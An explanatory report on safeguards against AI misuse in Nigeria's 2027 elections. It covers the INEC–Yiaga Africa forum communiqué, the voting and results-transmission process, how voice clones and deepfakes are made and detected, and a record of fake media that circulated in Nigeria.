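# INEC, Yiaga Africa and Safeguards against AI Threats to Nigeria's 2027 Elections

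## The 2027 elections and the October 2026 forum

Nigeria elects a president and a new National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and governors and state assemblies on 6 February. The AI and Democracy Forum met in Abuja from 14 to 16 October 2026 to consider how artificial intelligence could affect the vote. Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic organisation that observes elections, organised the forum with the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), the federal body that runs them, and other partners, including the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development and the Dataphyte Foundation. Google, Microsoft, TikTok, the German development agency GIZ, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation supported it. The participants issued a communiqué, which was made public through press reports such as allAfrica's *Nigeria: INEC, Others Seek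 Safeguards Against AI Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026). They warned that the elections could be undermined by deepfakes (video, images or sound made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not), cloned voices (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person) and coordinated disinformation, and that people could dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They also warned that if the commission's own software made an error in matching fingerprints or faces, or in reading figures from a result sheet, it could affect someone's right to vote or discredit a result. They asked for human checks on what such software flags, published rules, independent audits and faster action by technology platforms against deceptive impersonation.

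Electoral commissions from Senegal, Kenya, Gambia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Togo sent representatives, and security agencies, journalists and students also attended. A Premium Times report from the opening day, republished by allAfrica as *Nigeria: AI Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026), described a two-day event. Daily Trust, republished by allAfrica (2026), later gave the dates as 14 to 16 October and said that the communiqué came out on 20 October. The event probably lasted three days. Participants drew up a list of demands on technology platforms, even though Microsoft, Google and TikTok supported the meeting.

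### The commission and the observers

INEC registers voters, sets election dates and voting procedure, runs the polling units and declares the winners. Section 158 of the constitution frees it from outside direction in this work. During this year's dispute over electronic results, Vanguard reported a legal argument that INEC's power to make regulations covers how results are transmitted. But INEC cannot change the statute it works under, which is now the National Assembly's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026), the replacement for the 2022 act. allAfrica's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation* (2026) reports a November speech by INEC's chairman, the law professor Joash Amupitan, which his press secretary delivered. He said that even the deadline for journalists to obtain accreditation came from the Act, and that the commission could not extend it at will.

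Yiaga Africa has no power of this kind. It monitors elections, publishes its findings and presses for changes, but INEC can ignore it. In a typical episode earlier in 2026, 25 days before the governorship election in Ekiti State, its executive director, Samson Itodo, publicly asked where the commission's new regulations were. Kwen reported that Itodo said officials would need them to know how to transmit results and what to do when communications failed. The commission then issued its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026), though it is hard to say whether Itodo's question sped this up.

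### How many voters

The commission has to serve 176,846 polling units in 774 local government areas, spread over 36 states and the Federal Capital Territory. It plans to recruit about 1.41 million temporary staff, half for each election day. Amupitan told the forum that even in the capital territory, officials need about three hours to reach Kabi Ward and find little network coverage there.

Articles about these elections put the electorate at either 93.5 million or "more than 100 million". The smaller figure is the register for the previous general election, in 2023, which had 93,469,008 voters, up from 84,004,084 in 2019, according to Fabunmi (2026) in *2027: INEC adds 6.8 million new voters*. INEC then reopened registration in three phases between August 2025 and July 2026 and signed up 10,772,421 people, according to Suleiman (2026) in *Nigeria's Registered Voters Rise to 103 Million*.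 This produced a provisional register of 103.43 million, which the commission broke down by age, sex and state in October, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: 2027 - Middle-Aged Voters Dominate Nigeria's 103m Voter Register* (2026).

The total has since shrunk because INEC has been deleting duplicate and invalid entries, though reports differ on how many. *2027: Voters' register shrinks to 100m* (Innocent, 2026) reported on 26 November that the commission had removed more than 1.6 million records. Five days later, Amupitan told the political parties that about 2.4 million entries in the old register were invalid and another 331,608 new registrations were irregular, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: 2027 - INEC to Release New Voter Register* (2026). The later figures fit the announced total of about 100 million better, because subtracting both from 103.43 million leaves about 100.7 million,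 while subtracting only the earlier figure leaves nearly 102 million. INEC has promised the final register for 15 December. Until then, the best available figure is about 100 million, or some 565 registered voters per polling unit on average.

### The path of a vote

Nigerians vote on paper, and officials add up the results from paper. Electronic devices are used at two points, to check the voter's identity and to send out a picture of the count. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), by the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC), an Abuja non-profit, describes the whole process under the new Act.

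Voting starts with accreditation, when an official at the polling unit checks the voter's fingerprint or face with a portable device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS). BVAS also counts the voters it accredits. This count is the first control on fraud, because a polling unit may not report more votes than accredited voters. A device failure or tampering with the count therefore makes every later check unreliable.

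BVAS machines sometimes fail. Amupitan has partly blamed the temperature at which INEC stored them, and the commission has built climate-controlled stores in the states, bought about 57,000 more machines and cut the number of voters per machine from 1,250 to 850. He expects accreditation to take one to two minutes. In a mock exercise on 28 November, verification took under 25 seconds per voter in most places. One machine would need just under six hours to process 850 voters at 25 seconds each, but about fourteen hours at one minute each. Few polling units will have full turnout, but busy ones could still have long queues.

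Once accredited, the voter marks her ballot in private and drops it into a box in public view. When the poll closes, officials count the ballots on the spot. The presiding officer, who is in charge of the polling unit, writes the totals on Form EC8A, on which the rest of the process depends. The officer signs the form, has the parties' polling agents sign it and announces the result aloud. Police officers and party agents take copies.

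The presiding officer then uses the BVAS machine to send an image of the sheet to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), a public website. The machine also transmits the accreditation data. IReV shows each polling unit's result sheet, but the official totals do not come from it. Sani Adams, a national commissioner who spoke for Amupitan at an academic conference, said INEC had introduced BVAS and IReV so that citizens could see a polling unit's result before anyone could alter it on the way to collation, according to Arise News' *2027 polls: AI disinformation threatens election credibility, INEC warns*.

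Collation is the adding up of those results in stages. Officials carry the paper sheets under guard to the ward collation centre, and party agents may accompany them. Totals then go to the local government area, the state and, in a presidential election, the national centre. Before accepting a figure, the collation officer must compare the number of accredited voters with the BVAS record, the votes with the polling unit's result, and the transmitted data with what the officials wrote down. If someone disputes a figure, the officer must consult the original EC8A forms, the data on the BVAS device, and the accreditation data and results it transmitted. If the figure is wrong, officials collate again and announce a corrected one.

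Finally, a returning officer declares the winner, which gives the result legal effect. Under section 65 of the new Act, INEC may review a declaration that an official made under duress or after improper collation. PLAC's *INEC's Power to Review Election Results Under Section 65* (2026) records that the 2022 Act had already allowed a limited review within seven days.

The system looks strong on paper because it produces several independent records of the same count. PLAC's reservations are about how people carry it out. Collation officers may apply the checks unevenly from place to place, sheets can go missing in transit, and comparing the four records helps only if the officer has all four and uses them.

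The law's rules on transmitting results also have a weakness. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Results in Nigeria* (2026) recounts that the House of Representatives wanted an unqualified duty to send results in real time, alongside physical collation. The Senate first wanted to keep the old wording, and conceded only in part after public criticism. Section 60(3) now requires the presiding officer to transmit the result, but if transmission fails because of "communication failure", the signed Form EC8A becomes the primary basis for collation and declaration. The law firm OAL has pointed out that the drafters never defined the phrase. It might mean that a village has no network, that the signal is intermittent, or something else. Mike Igini, a former state head of INEC, is among those who have warned that the exception may become the norm.

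Some fallback is surely necessary in a country with wards like Kabi. But an official who doesn't want his sheet photographed could falsely report a bad signal, and nobody in Abuja could easily tell that the report was false.

### What went wrong in 2023

INEC had raised expectations before the last presidential election. In *Improvements in Election Result Management in Nigeria* (2023), Mahmood Yakubu, then INEC's chairman, explained that BVAS would store an image of each Form EC8A and transmit it for collation. INEC's explainer from the same month, *Electronic Transmission Collation Of Result* (2023), described parallel manual and electronic routes, with the electronic result used to settle any dispute over the paper result. The rules for that election also had a clause on uploading results to IReV.

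On 25 February 2023, Nigerians voted for a president and the National Assembly at the same polling units. INEC uploaded the legislative result sheets to IReV, but the presidential sheets were late, and it continued collating from paper. The commission blamed technical hitches in scaling up a portal it had previously used for single-state elections, and denied that anyone had broken into its systems. European Union observers concluded that operational failures and a lack of transparency had severely damaged public trust in the commission.

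The Supreme Court held that the missing uploads could not have affected the result. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in LawPavilion's *A Legal Analysis of Nigeria Electoral Reform Amendment Bill 2026*, that the regulations let officials use the copies of Form EC8A held by police officers and party agents when no electronic transmission took place. This is coherent as law, but it did little to help voters who had expected to check the count themselves, because they do not hold those copies. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Result* (2026) describes INEC's shift to the view that its officials' public assurances have no evidential value. It argues that this weakened public trust by exposing a gap between what voters had heard from INEC and what the commission would stand by in law.

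INEC's *Prof. Amupitan Seeks NPC's Support to Rebuild Trust, Safeguard Credible 2027 Elections* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Amupitan asked the National Peace Committee, which brokers peace accords between parties, to help rebuild public trust. He has also defended the technology, telling a visiting delegation after this year's Osun State governorship election that more than 98 per cent of results had reached IReV in recent elections, according to allAfrica.

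That is a good rate, but it is weaker evidence about January than it looks, because the recent contests were single-state elections and by-elections. None of them put the whole country's results through the portal at once, and INEC itself blames the national scale for the portal's failure in 2023. The forum's participants seem to have had this in mind when they asked for stress tests of the upload and transmission systems. In a national election, even a 98 per cent rate would leave about 3,500 polling units without a picture. Those units have roughly two million registered voters between them, and people would argue about their results in a close race.

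### The keynote and the reply

This history explains why Amupitan opened the October forum by asking whether algorithms would decide the vote. "Algorithms will not, and must never, decide the 2027 vote," he said. He added that the choice belonged to the Nigerian people and that AI should serve democracy, not control it.

The pledge appears easy to keep, since nobody had proposed letting software choose the president. The speech was more informative about the jobs Amupitan did want to give to AI, which included planning delivery routes from traffic, weather and security data, forecasting demand for election materials, finding duplicate fingerprints and faces among registered voters, and defending INEC's systems against attack. He said the commission had already tested some of these systems in elections held since he took office, and that materials had gone out earlier and voting had started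 sooner.

He also wanted algorithms to check uploaded result sheets for arithmetical inconsistencies, unusual patterns and poor image quality before the sheets entered the results management system. He stressed that human collation would remain the statutory standard for declaring a winner, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: 2027 - I've Handed Everything Over to God, Says INEC Chairman* (2026). But a program that flags suspicious-looking sheets still has some influence over what the human collators see and when, and one that flags duplicate registrations has some influence over who can vote. Most of the forum's recommendations to INEC concern how much influence is too much, which the pledge does not settle.

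Itodo told the forum that rebuilding public confidence would be one of the major challenges before the elections, and he warned against opaque AI platforms for results. He had given his reasons at greater length two months earlier in *Seven actions INEC must take to build trust in election results* (Itodo, 2026). There he called results management the most contested phase of Nigerian elections, when people alter, substitute or fabricate results and officials are open to corruption.

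If he is right about that, AI enters a process that many Nigerians already distrust. A program that catches impossible totals could make fraud at collation harder, but if nobody outside INEC can inspect it, a losing party has one more thing to blame, whether or not the program made a mistake. Itodo runs an organisation that campaigns for electoral reform, so his is not a neutral estimate of how common such fraud is. His concern about opacity does not depend on that estimate, though, and a former INEC commissioner shares it. On 15 October, while the forum was sitting, Eboesomi (2026), in *2027: Ex-INEC commissioner raises concerns over AI use in results management*, reported that the former commissioner wanted clear, published rules before INEC used AI in anything as sensitive as results.

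### What the communiqué commits anyone to

Press reports of the communiqué mix promises with requests, though the two carry very different weight. INEC, Microsoft and the West African regional bodies promised to do certain things, and the rest are requests that the participants made of others.

| Body | What it said it would do | What the forum asked of it |
|---|---|---|
| INEC | Finish an AI governance framework; adopt a binding principle of human oversight; use AI against cyberattacks | Publish the framework and a protocol for handling result sheets; allow independent audits before the vote; buy technology openly and hold vendors to account; have people investigate every AI alert before anyone deletes a voter or rejects a result |
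| Microsoft | Load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems, to help restrict misleading synthetic images of them | The same as other platforms |
| Technology platforms | No joint promise | Label AI-made political content; open up political advertising; moderate better in Nigerian languages; act quickly on impersonation |
| ECOWAS, the West African bloc, and its network of electoral commissions | Finish common guidelines on AI in elections | No separate request |
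| Parties and candidates | No promise | Adopt an ethical code on AI |
| Newsrooms | No promise | Set up digital forensics desks; teach the public to spot manipulated content |

INEC also proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition of media organisations, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications operators. The proposal depends on these groups agreeing to join.

The communiqué is a statement by the people who attended the meeting, and it binds nobody. No court will enforce it, and INEC breaks no law if it publishes nothing. The promises carry some moral weight because the bodies made them in public, in front of electoral commissions from six other African countries, and Yiaga Africa can be relied on to raise them again. To bind its own officials to human oversight, INEC would have to write the principle into its regulations or another instrument they must follow.

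There has been progress on one of the promises since October. On 1 December Amupitan told the parties that INEC had adopted its AI governance framework, after working on it with IFES and the British High Commission. The forum had asked for a published, election-specific document explaining where INEC means to use AI, on what data, with which safeguards, and what its vendors are responsible for. Amupitan announced only the adoption. With six weeks to go, parties and observers need the text if they want to hold the commission to it.

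## How deepfakes and cloned voices are made and detected

Suppose that on the evening of 15 January 2027, hours before the polls open, a fake 20-second recording of an INEC national commissioner spreads on WhatsApp. In it, he seems to say that materials have not reached several states and that the presidential vote will take place a week later. A Daily Trust editorial that allAfrica republished in September imagined a similar case, in which a fabricated video showed an electoral official announcing a result that did not exist.

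### What counts as a deepfake

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines deepfakes as highly realistic media generated or manipulated with deep neural networks. A recording of an election commissioner is therefore a deepfake if a neural network generated the voice. If someone used an ordinary audio editor to cut "not" out of "we will not postpone the vote", the recording is a "cheapfake", though it could keep just as many voters at home.

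| What voters receive | How someone made it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | Software generated the commissioner's voice, or changed his face or mouth in a video | His denial, and sometimes traces in the file |
| Cheap edit | Someone cut, spliced or slowed a genuine recording | The full original |
| Old clip with a new caption | Someone reposted a genuine announcement from an earlier election | The date it first appeared |
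| Forged screenshot | Someone typed a false notice into a picture of INEC's website | The website itself |
| Labelled satire | A comedian imitated the commissioner, with or without AI, and said so | The label, until somebody crops it off |

INEC postponed the 2019 presidential election by a week, only hours before voting was due to start, and an old clip of that announcement could be passed off as news about 2027. A deepfake detector would correctly find no AI in the footage, but anyone who took it to mean that the 2027 vote was off would still stay at home. Lin and colleagues raise a similar concern about platforms that label AI content, since users may come to trust whatever carries no label.

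Some cases are hard to classify. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, sorted media that people had shared online and suspected of being fake. They counted a video as real if it had been dubbed with a new voice but the pictures were unchanged, and as fake if AI had altered the mouth to match new words. Their trained labellers sometimes mixed up the two. The researchers also concluded that nobody could reliably tell a highly skilled human mimic from a synthetic voice, so a good impersonator could record the commissioner's announcement without AI.

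### Cloning a voice

Cloning starts with a sample of the person speaking. INEC's commissioners give press conferences, so samples of their voices are public.

A program called an encoder turns the sample into a speaker representation, which is a list of numbers that captures how someone sounds and, as far as possible, leaves out what he was saying. Two recordings of one person should produce similar lists. Engineers usually measure how alike two lists *a* and *b* are by their cosine similarity:

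cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used lists of 192 numbers to find the closest-sounding stranger for each of 220 American speakers. Those pairs had an average similarity of 0.6. A good clone of the commissioner's voice should score higher than that when compared with his real speeches.

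Somebody then types the words, and a second program, the decoder, generates speech that fits both the text and the speaker representation. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes this two-part design and notes that the decoder can also take another person's recording and replace the voice while keeping the words. Many recent decoders predict short coded units of sound one after another, much as a chatbot predicts text, and then convert the codes into audio. Others start with random noise and refine it into speech.

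### Swapping a face or generating a video

In a face swap, software tracks the head position and expression of a person in an existing video, draws someone else's face with the same position and expression, and blends it into each frame. Lip-syncing takes a genuine video of a commissioner and redraws only the area around his mouth to match new sound, so the room, the banner and most of his face are real.

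Software can also generate the whole scene. Most such systems use diffusion, in which developers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a new picture that fits a written description or a photograph. Video is harder because the face and background must stay consistent from frame to frame. Lin and colleagues think this is one reason political deepfakes are short. About three quarters of the videos in their collection lasted less than a minute.

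### What it takes in 2026

A voice can be cloned from a very short recording. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for an 85% match to the original voice. Barrington and her colleagues made each clone from two recordings, and the clips they used averaged about five seconds. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes per speaker, less than the length of a press conference.

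Voice cloning is also cheap. Barrington and colleagues reported that an instant cloning service cost $5 a month. They recount that a man was paid $150 to make the fake call in which President Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in a 2024 primary. INEC said this September that manipulated audio, video and images had become cheaper to make and harder to recognise. Sound remains easier to fake than video because audio generators need less computing power and their developers can collect training data more easily, according to *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025).

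Cloning a voice takes little skill, although a good clone takes some patience. Lavan and colleagues used a commercial service on ordinary settings, listened to the results and regenerated sentences with obvious flaws. Anyone who can use a web form and hear such flaws could do the same.

Nigerian languages are probably not much of an obstacle to voice cloning either. Techsoma Africa, a technology news site, has reported on a Nigerian developer's platform that produces synthetic speech in Nigerian English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin. The platform uses stock voices, so this does not prove that anyone can clone a particular commissioner's voice in Hausa.

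People who know a speaker with a strong accent may find a clone of that person's voice easier to detect. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 Mandarin speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard ones. The 67 listeners found the clones less like the originals when the speakers had regional accents. Cloning also made speech easier to understand, especially accented speech, which suggests that the software had smoothed the accents out. The study excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own region, who might have noticed more. A commissioner's clone might also have a weaker Nigerian accent than he does, but findings about Mandarin are not reliable evidence for Nigerian speech.

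### Whether people can tell

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both clips were of the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes to two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and had to say whether each was real or AI-generated, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, which means they called 33% of the real voices fake. A voter's feeling that a commissioner "sounds fake" in a recording is therefore weak evidence that the recording is fake.

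Clones did less well in a larger test. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 American public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person made on different occasions. People's voices vary with the room, the microphone and their mood. Most of these listeners could not name the speaker, and few Nigerians could name an INEC national commissioner from his voice.

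In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a repeat with another fifty, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, which took away some clues listeners might use. But a faker can also choose his best attempt, and an official reading a prepared statement doesn't hesitate much.

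For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged real recordings and clips from 138 speech generators. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. They had the most trouble with fakes from commercial generators, which a faker is most likely to use, and recognised 61.3% of them. Accuracy on real recordings was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in the earlier game. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. They may be right, but the newer game also used different real recordings, some of which may have sounded odder.

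Players improved slightly with practice, from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. They were shown the correct answer after each round, which is feedback that WhatsApp users don't get.

These figures are fairly typical. Most studies find that people classify voice clones with 60% to 80% accuracy, according to the overview in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), and the choice of generator alone can change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Accuracy was much lower in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), where participants correctly classified an average of only 6 of 16 scam-call clips, which is below chance. With so few clips, a few misleading ones could explain that result.

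There is less recent evidence about video. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found that accuracy was 55.5% across all media and highest for audio, at 62%. Barrington and colleagues mention a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. But most of those viewers knew the politicians well, and the commissioner is less famous than they are.

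### How detection software works

Developers build a detector by collecting many recordings labelled real or fake and adjusting a neural network until it can tell them apart. The network then produces a score for each new clip, and the user treats the clip as fake if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

Researchers summarise this trade-off with two measures. The equal error rate is the share of fakes the detector misses at the threshold where it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50% and an AUC of 0.5.

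Detectors can be very accurate in laboratory tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, reports an equal error rate of 0.23% on more than 900,000 recordings in 13 languages. However, all the fakes came from open-source generators, and none came from the commercial services that Müller and Choong's players found hardest.

A detector can also learn accidental patterns in its training data. If most of the fakes in that data happen to have the same kind of distortion, the detector may detect that distortion rather than the fakery. This is one reason to test detectors on material that people have actually shared.

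### Accuracy on clips that have circulated

Chandra and colleagues gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, in 52 languages. Open-source detectors with AUCs of at least 0.87 on their original test sets scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips.

The audio figure may overstate the software's accuracy. Where the researchers could not trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so they were partly checking detectors against other detectors. But people had submitted many of these items because they could not decide for themselves whether they were real, which makes the collection harder to classify than what usually circulates on WhatsApp. The commercial detectors date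 from December 2024, and both they and the generators have probably improved since.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, mostly American. No academic or government detector exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but they also had trouble with video.

Speech detectors did worse when tested on a wider range of languages and platforms. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected genuine and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven platforms in 14 languages. One detector had an equal error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory set and 49.4% on these recordings. The other ten detectors they tested all had rates of 40% or more. Retraining a detector on more varied speech lowered its rate to about 28% at best, which is still far too high to support a public announcement.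 These were research models, so a newsroom that subscribes to a commercial product might do better.

Simple additions to a clip can also mislead a detector. Chandra and colleagues found that background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 percentage points, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes. Someone who put the commissioner's cloned voice over a news jingle might evade detection by accident.

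### Messaging apps and compression

Phones and messaging apps compress sound to make files smaller. They try to discard only detail the ear won't miss, but detectors may depend on that detail. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that compression significantly impaired detection even when the audio still sounded good. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) likewise describes a recurring problem in which detectors trained on clean sound are less accurate on audio that has passed through phone networks and messaging apps.

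Common compression formats such as MP3 and Opus reduce detectors' accuracy moderately, while newer formats that compress sound with neural networks reduce it severely, according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same paper warns that a detector can learn to treat marks of compression as signs of fakery, and so flag a genuine voice message. Similarly, the blocky patterns that social networks leave when they compress images often resemble traces of a deepfake, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025).

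A desk examining the postponement recording should therefore ask for the earliest copy it can get. A version that someone played on one phone, recorded on another and uploaded to Facebook has lost much of the information the software uses.

### Nigerian languages and accents

There seems to be no published figure for how well detectors work on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. The closest evidence is for Swahili, an East African language unrelated to Hausa and only distantly related to Yoruba and Igbo.

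*When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev et al., 2026) tested 11 public detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, with Swahili the only African one. The share of Swahili fakes that a detector caught ranged from 0.22% to 99.62%. The test contained no genuine speech, so a detector could score well by calling nearly everything fake. The one that caught 99.62% had an equal error rate of about 41% on the mix of genuine and fake recordings that the researchers used to set its threshold. In *DeepFense* (2026), one family of detectors had error rates of about 15% on Swahili, while others had about 2%. The choice of detector evidently matters a great deal, and a good score in English is a poor guide to choosing one.

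*Towards End-to-End Training of Automatic Speech Recognition for Nigerian Pidgin* reports that a speech recognition model built for English got 73.7% of words wrong in Nigerian Pidgin, and a related model still got 29.6% wrong after training on Pidgin recordings. Transcribing words is a different task from detecting fakes, but detectors often build on the same kind of speech model, so they could well have similar trouble with Pidgin.

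A fact-checker in the region complained in *The growing threat of audio deepfakes*, published by the Nigerian fact-checking project Dubawa, that detection tools sometimes gave false results even on clips of the user's own voice. He advised colleagues to test each tool on one recording they knew to be genuine and another they knew to be fake, and never to rely on software alone.

INEC could do this on a larger scale. It has many genuine recordings of its commissioners in several languages and accents. It could send these through common messaging apps and count how many a detector wrongly flags as fake. This would take a few days and give INEC a better estimate for its purposes than any published test. *FlowFake* (2026), which presents another detector, recommends measuring errors separately by language and accent before using such a tool where false alarms would affect some groups more than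 others.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms if it were used on every clip, because most clips are genuine. If INEC's monitoring desk collected 10,000 clips that mention the election, 1% of them fake, and its detector correctly classified 90% of both the fake and the genuine clips, it would flag 90 fake clips and 990 genuine ones.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
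|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine clips | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged clips are fake, or about one in twelve, even though the detector is working as expected. There are 99 times as many genuine clips as fakes, so wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine clips produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the fakes. Checking every flagged clip at ten minutes each would take 180 hours of staff time, and would not catch the ten fakes the detector missed.

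A better detector would help, but perhaps less than expected. If 100 of 10,000 clips were fake, a detector with 99% accuracy would flag 99 fakes and 99 genuine clips, so half of its alarms would be false. If two detectors with 90% accuracy were used instead, the second checking only the clips flagged by the first, 81 fakes and 99 genuine clips would remain flagged, assuming the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, since the same compression or accent can confuse both.

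The desk would get better results by examining only clips that voters, journalists or party agents have already reported as suspicious. If 300 of 1,000 such clips are fake, the same 90% detector flags 270 of the fakes and 70 genuine clips, so about four alarms in five are correct.

This matters for the new AI division that Amupitan announced in November within INEC's technology department to deal with deepfakes, synthetic voices and fabricated videos, as allAfrica reported. The division's software could sensibly decide which clips staff look at first, but it should not decide which ones INEC publicly calls fake. If flooding forced a postponement in one state and the division denounced the genuine announcement, voters would travel to closed polling units and have less reason to believe INEC's next denial.

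INEC hardly needs a detector for the invented recording. It can ask the commissioner what he said and check whether the commission took any such decision, which would expose a simple edit or an old clip just as well as a deepfake. A newsroom can call INEC and check its official channels before repeating the claim. Detection software is more useful when journalists have no way to know the answer, as with a leaked call between two politicians who both deny it. But an editor would then have to explain the verdict to a doubtful public, and a neural network's score alone would give her little to explain it with.

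## Whether fake recordings change elections

The forum's warning about deepfakes amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. People will make convincing fakes about the 2027 elections.
2. Many voters will see or hear them before a correction arrives.
3. Enough of those voters will believe them.
4. Believing them will change how people vote, whether they vote, or whether the election is peaceful.

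Nigerian fact-checkers have collected good evidence that people make and share fakes. Evidence about how fakes affect voters is weaker and comes mostly from experiments and elections abroad.

### The 2023 campaign

Nigeria's best-known election fake spread on 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential vote. In it, Atiku Abubakar, the candidate of the People's Democratic Party (PDP), seemed to plot with his running mate and the governor of Sokoto State to rig the election. View counts suggest that thousands of people heard it. Shibayan (2023), in *FACT CHECK*, debunked it the same day for the news site TheCable, finding that someone had spliced together pieces of old speeches. The background noise changed between pieces, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men. CDD Fact Check, part of the Centre for Democracy and Development, reached the same conclusion. The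 newspaper Leadership reported that Atiku's spokesman also described a montage of speeches. Shibayan called the recording a deepfake, but used a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration.

The faker therefore probably used an ordinary audio editor. Even so, Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections* treats the recording as an audio deepfake, and George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, list Nigeria's 2023 vote among those that harmful AI-generated content influenced. The recording is poor support for that claim, but it does show that somebody could fake a damaging recording of a candidate on the eve of an election without AI.

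A second recording appeared after the vote. In it, former president Olusegun Obasanjo seemed to tell Donald Duke, a former state governor, that young people should reject the result even if the authorities killed some of them. PRNigeria, which published a transcript, could not find the audio on the website of the newspaper that had supposedly released it. *FACT CHECK* (Olagunju, 2023), also for TheCable, concluded that the recording was doctored. Nobody seems to have shown that AI was involved in this recording either.

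Dubawa also describes videos from that campaign in which Elon Musk, Donald Trump and Hollywood actors appeared to endorse Peter Obi of the Labour Party. It attributes them mainly to enthusiastic supporters rather than his campaign. Obi, Atiku and President Bola Tinubu, who won in 2023, are all running again in January.

### What has circulated since

Fakes that clearly involve AI have become common since 2025. Dubawa recorded many up to July of that year, and Anjorin's *Six AI-generated deepfakes that deceived Nigerians in 2025* added later ones. Lateef's *How AI-Generated Video Was Used To Fake Bandit Attacks In Benin* covered the most widely viewed case. The Guardian Nigeria's *Florence Ajimobi denies viral 2027 election video, says it's AI-generated* reported a denial by a former first lady of Oyo State.

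| Date | What people saw or heard | Evidence of AI | Known reach | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tinubu promises petrol at 100 naira a litre | A false voice over a 2023 video; AI not established | 91,200 views by July 2025 | Dubawa, from the original video |
| May 2025 | Trump talks about Nigeria's oil, politics and army | AI-generated | 421,500 views | Dubawa |
| June 2025 | A newsreader says soldiers are guarding cattle in Yelwata, days after gunmen killed over 100 people there | AI-generated | Spread on WhatsApp and Telegram; no count | PRNigeria |
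| July 2025 | Obi has tea with the late military ruler Sani Abacha | AI-generated image | 134,000 views in eight days | Dubawa and PRNigeria |
| 2025 | The Muslim cleric Ahmad Gumi asks the government to budget for bandits' welfare | Two detectors, and a voice unlike his | No count | Anjorin |
| January 2026 | Florence Ajimobi makes inflammatory remarks about the 2027 Oyo election | Her office says so | No count | Her office |
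| June 2026 | Bandits have surrounded Benin City | AI-generated | Over 2 million views and 24,000 shares | Dubawa, as Lateef reported |

The claim that the recording in the Ajimobi case is fake rests largely on the word of the person it embarrassed. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless lists it as a deepfake. A count of such entries may therefore include some recordings that have been denied but not shown to be fake.

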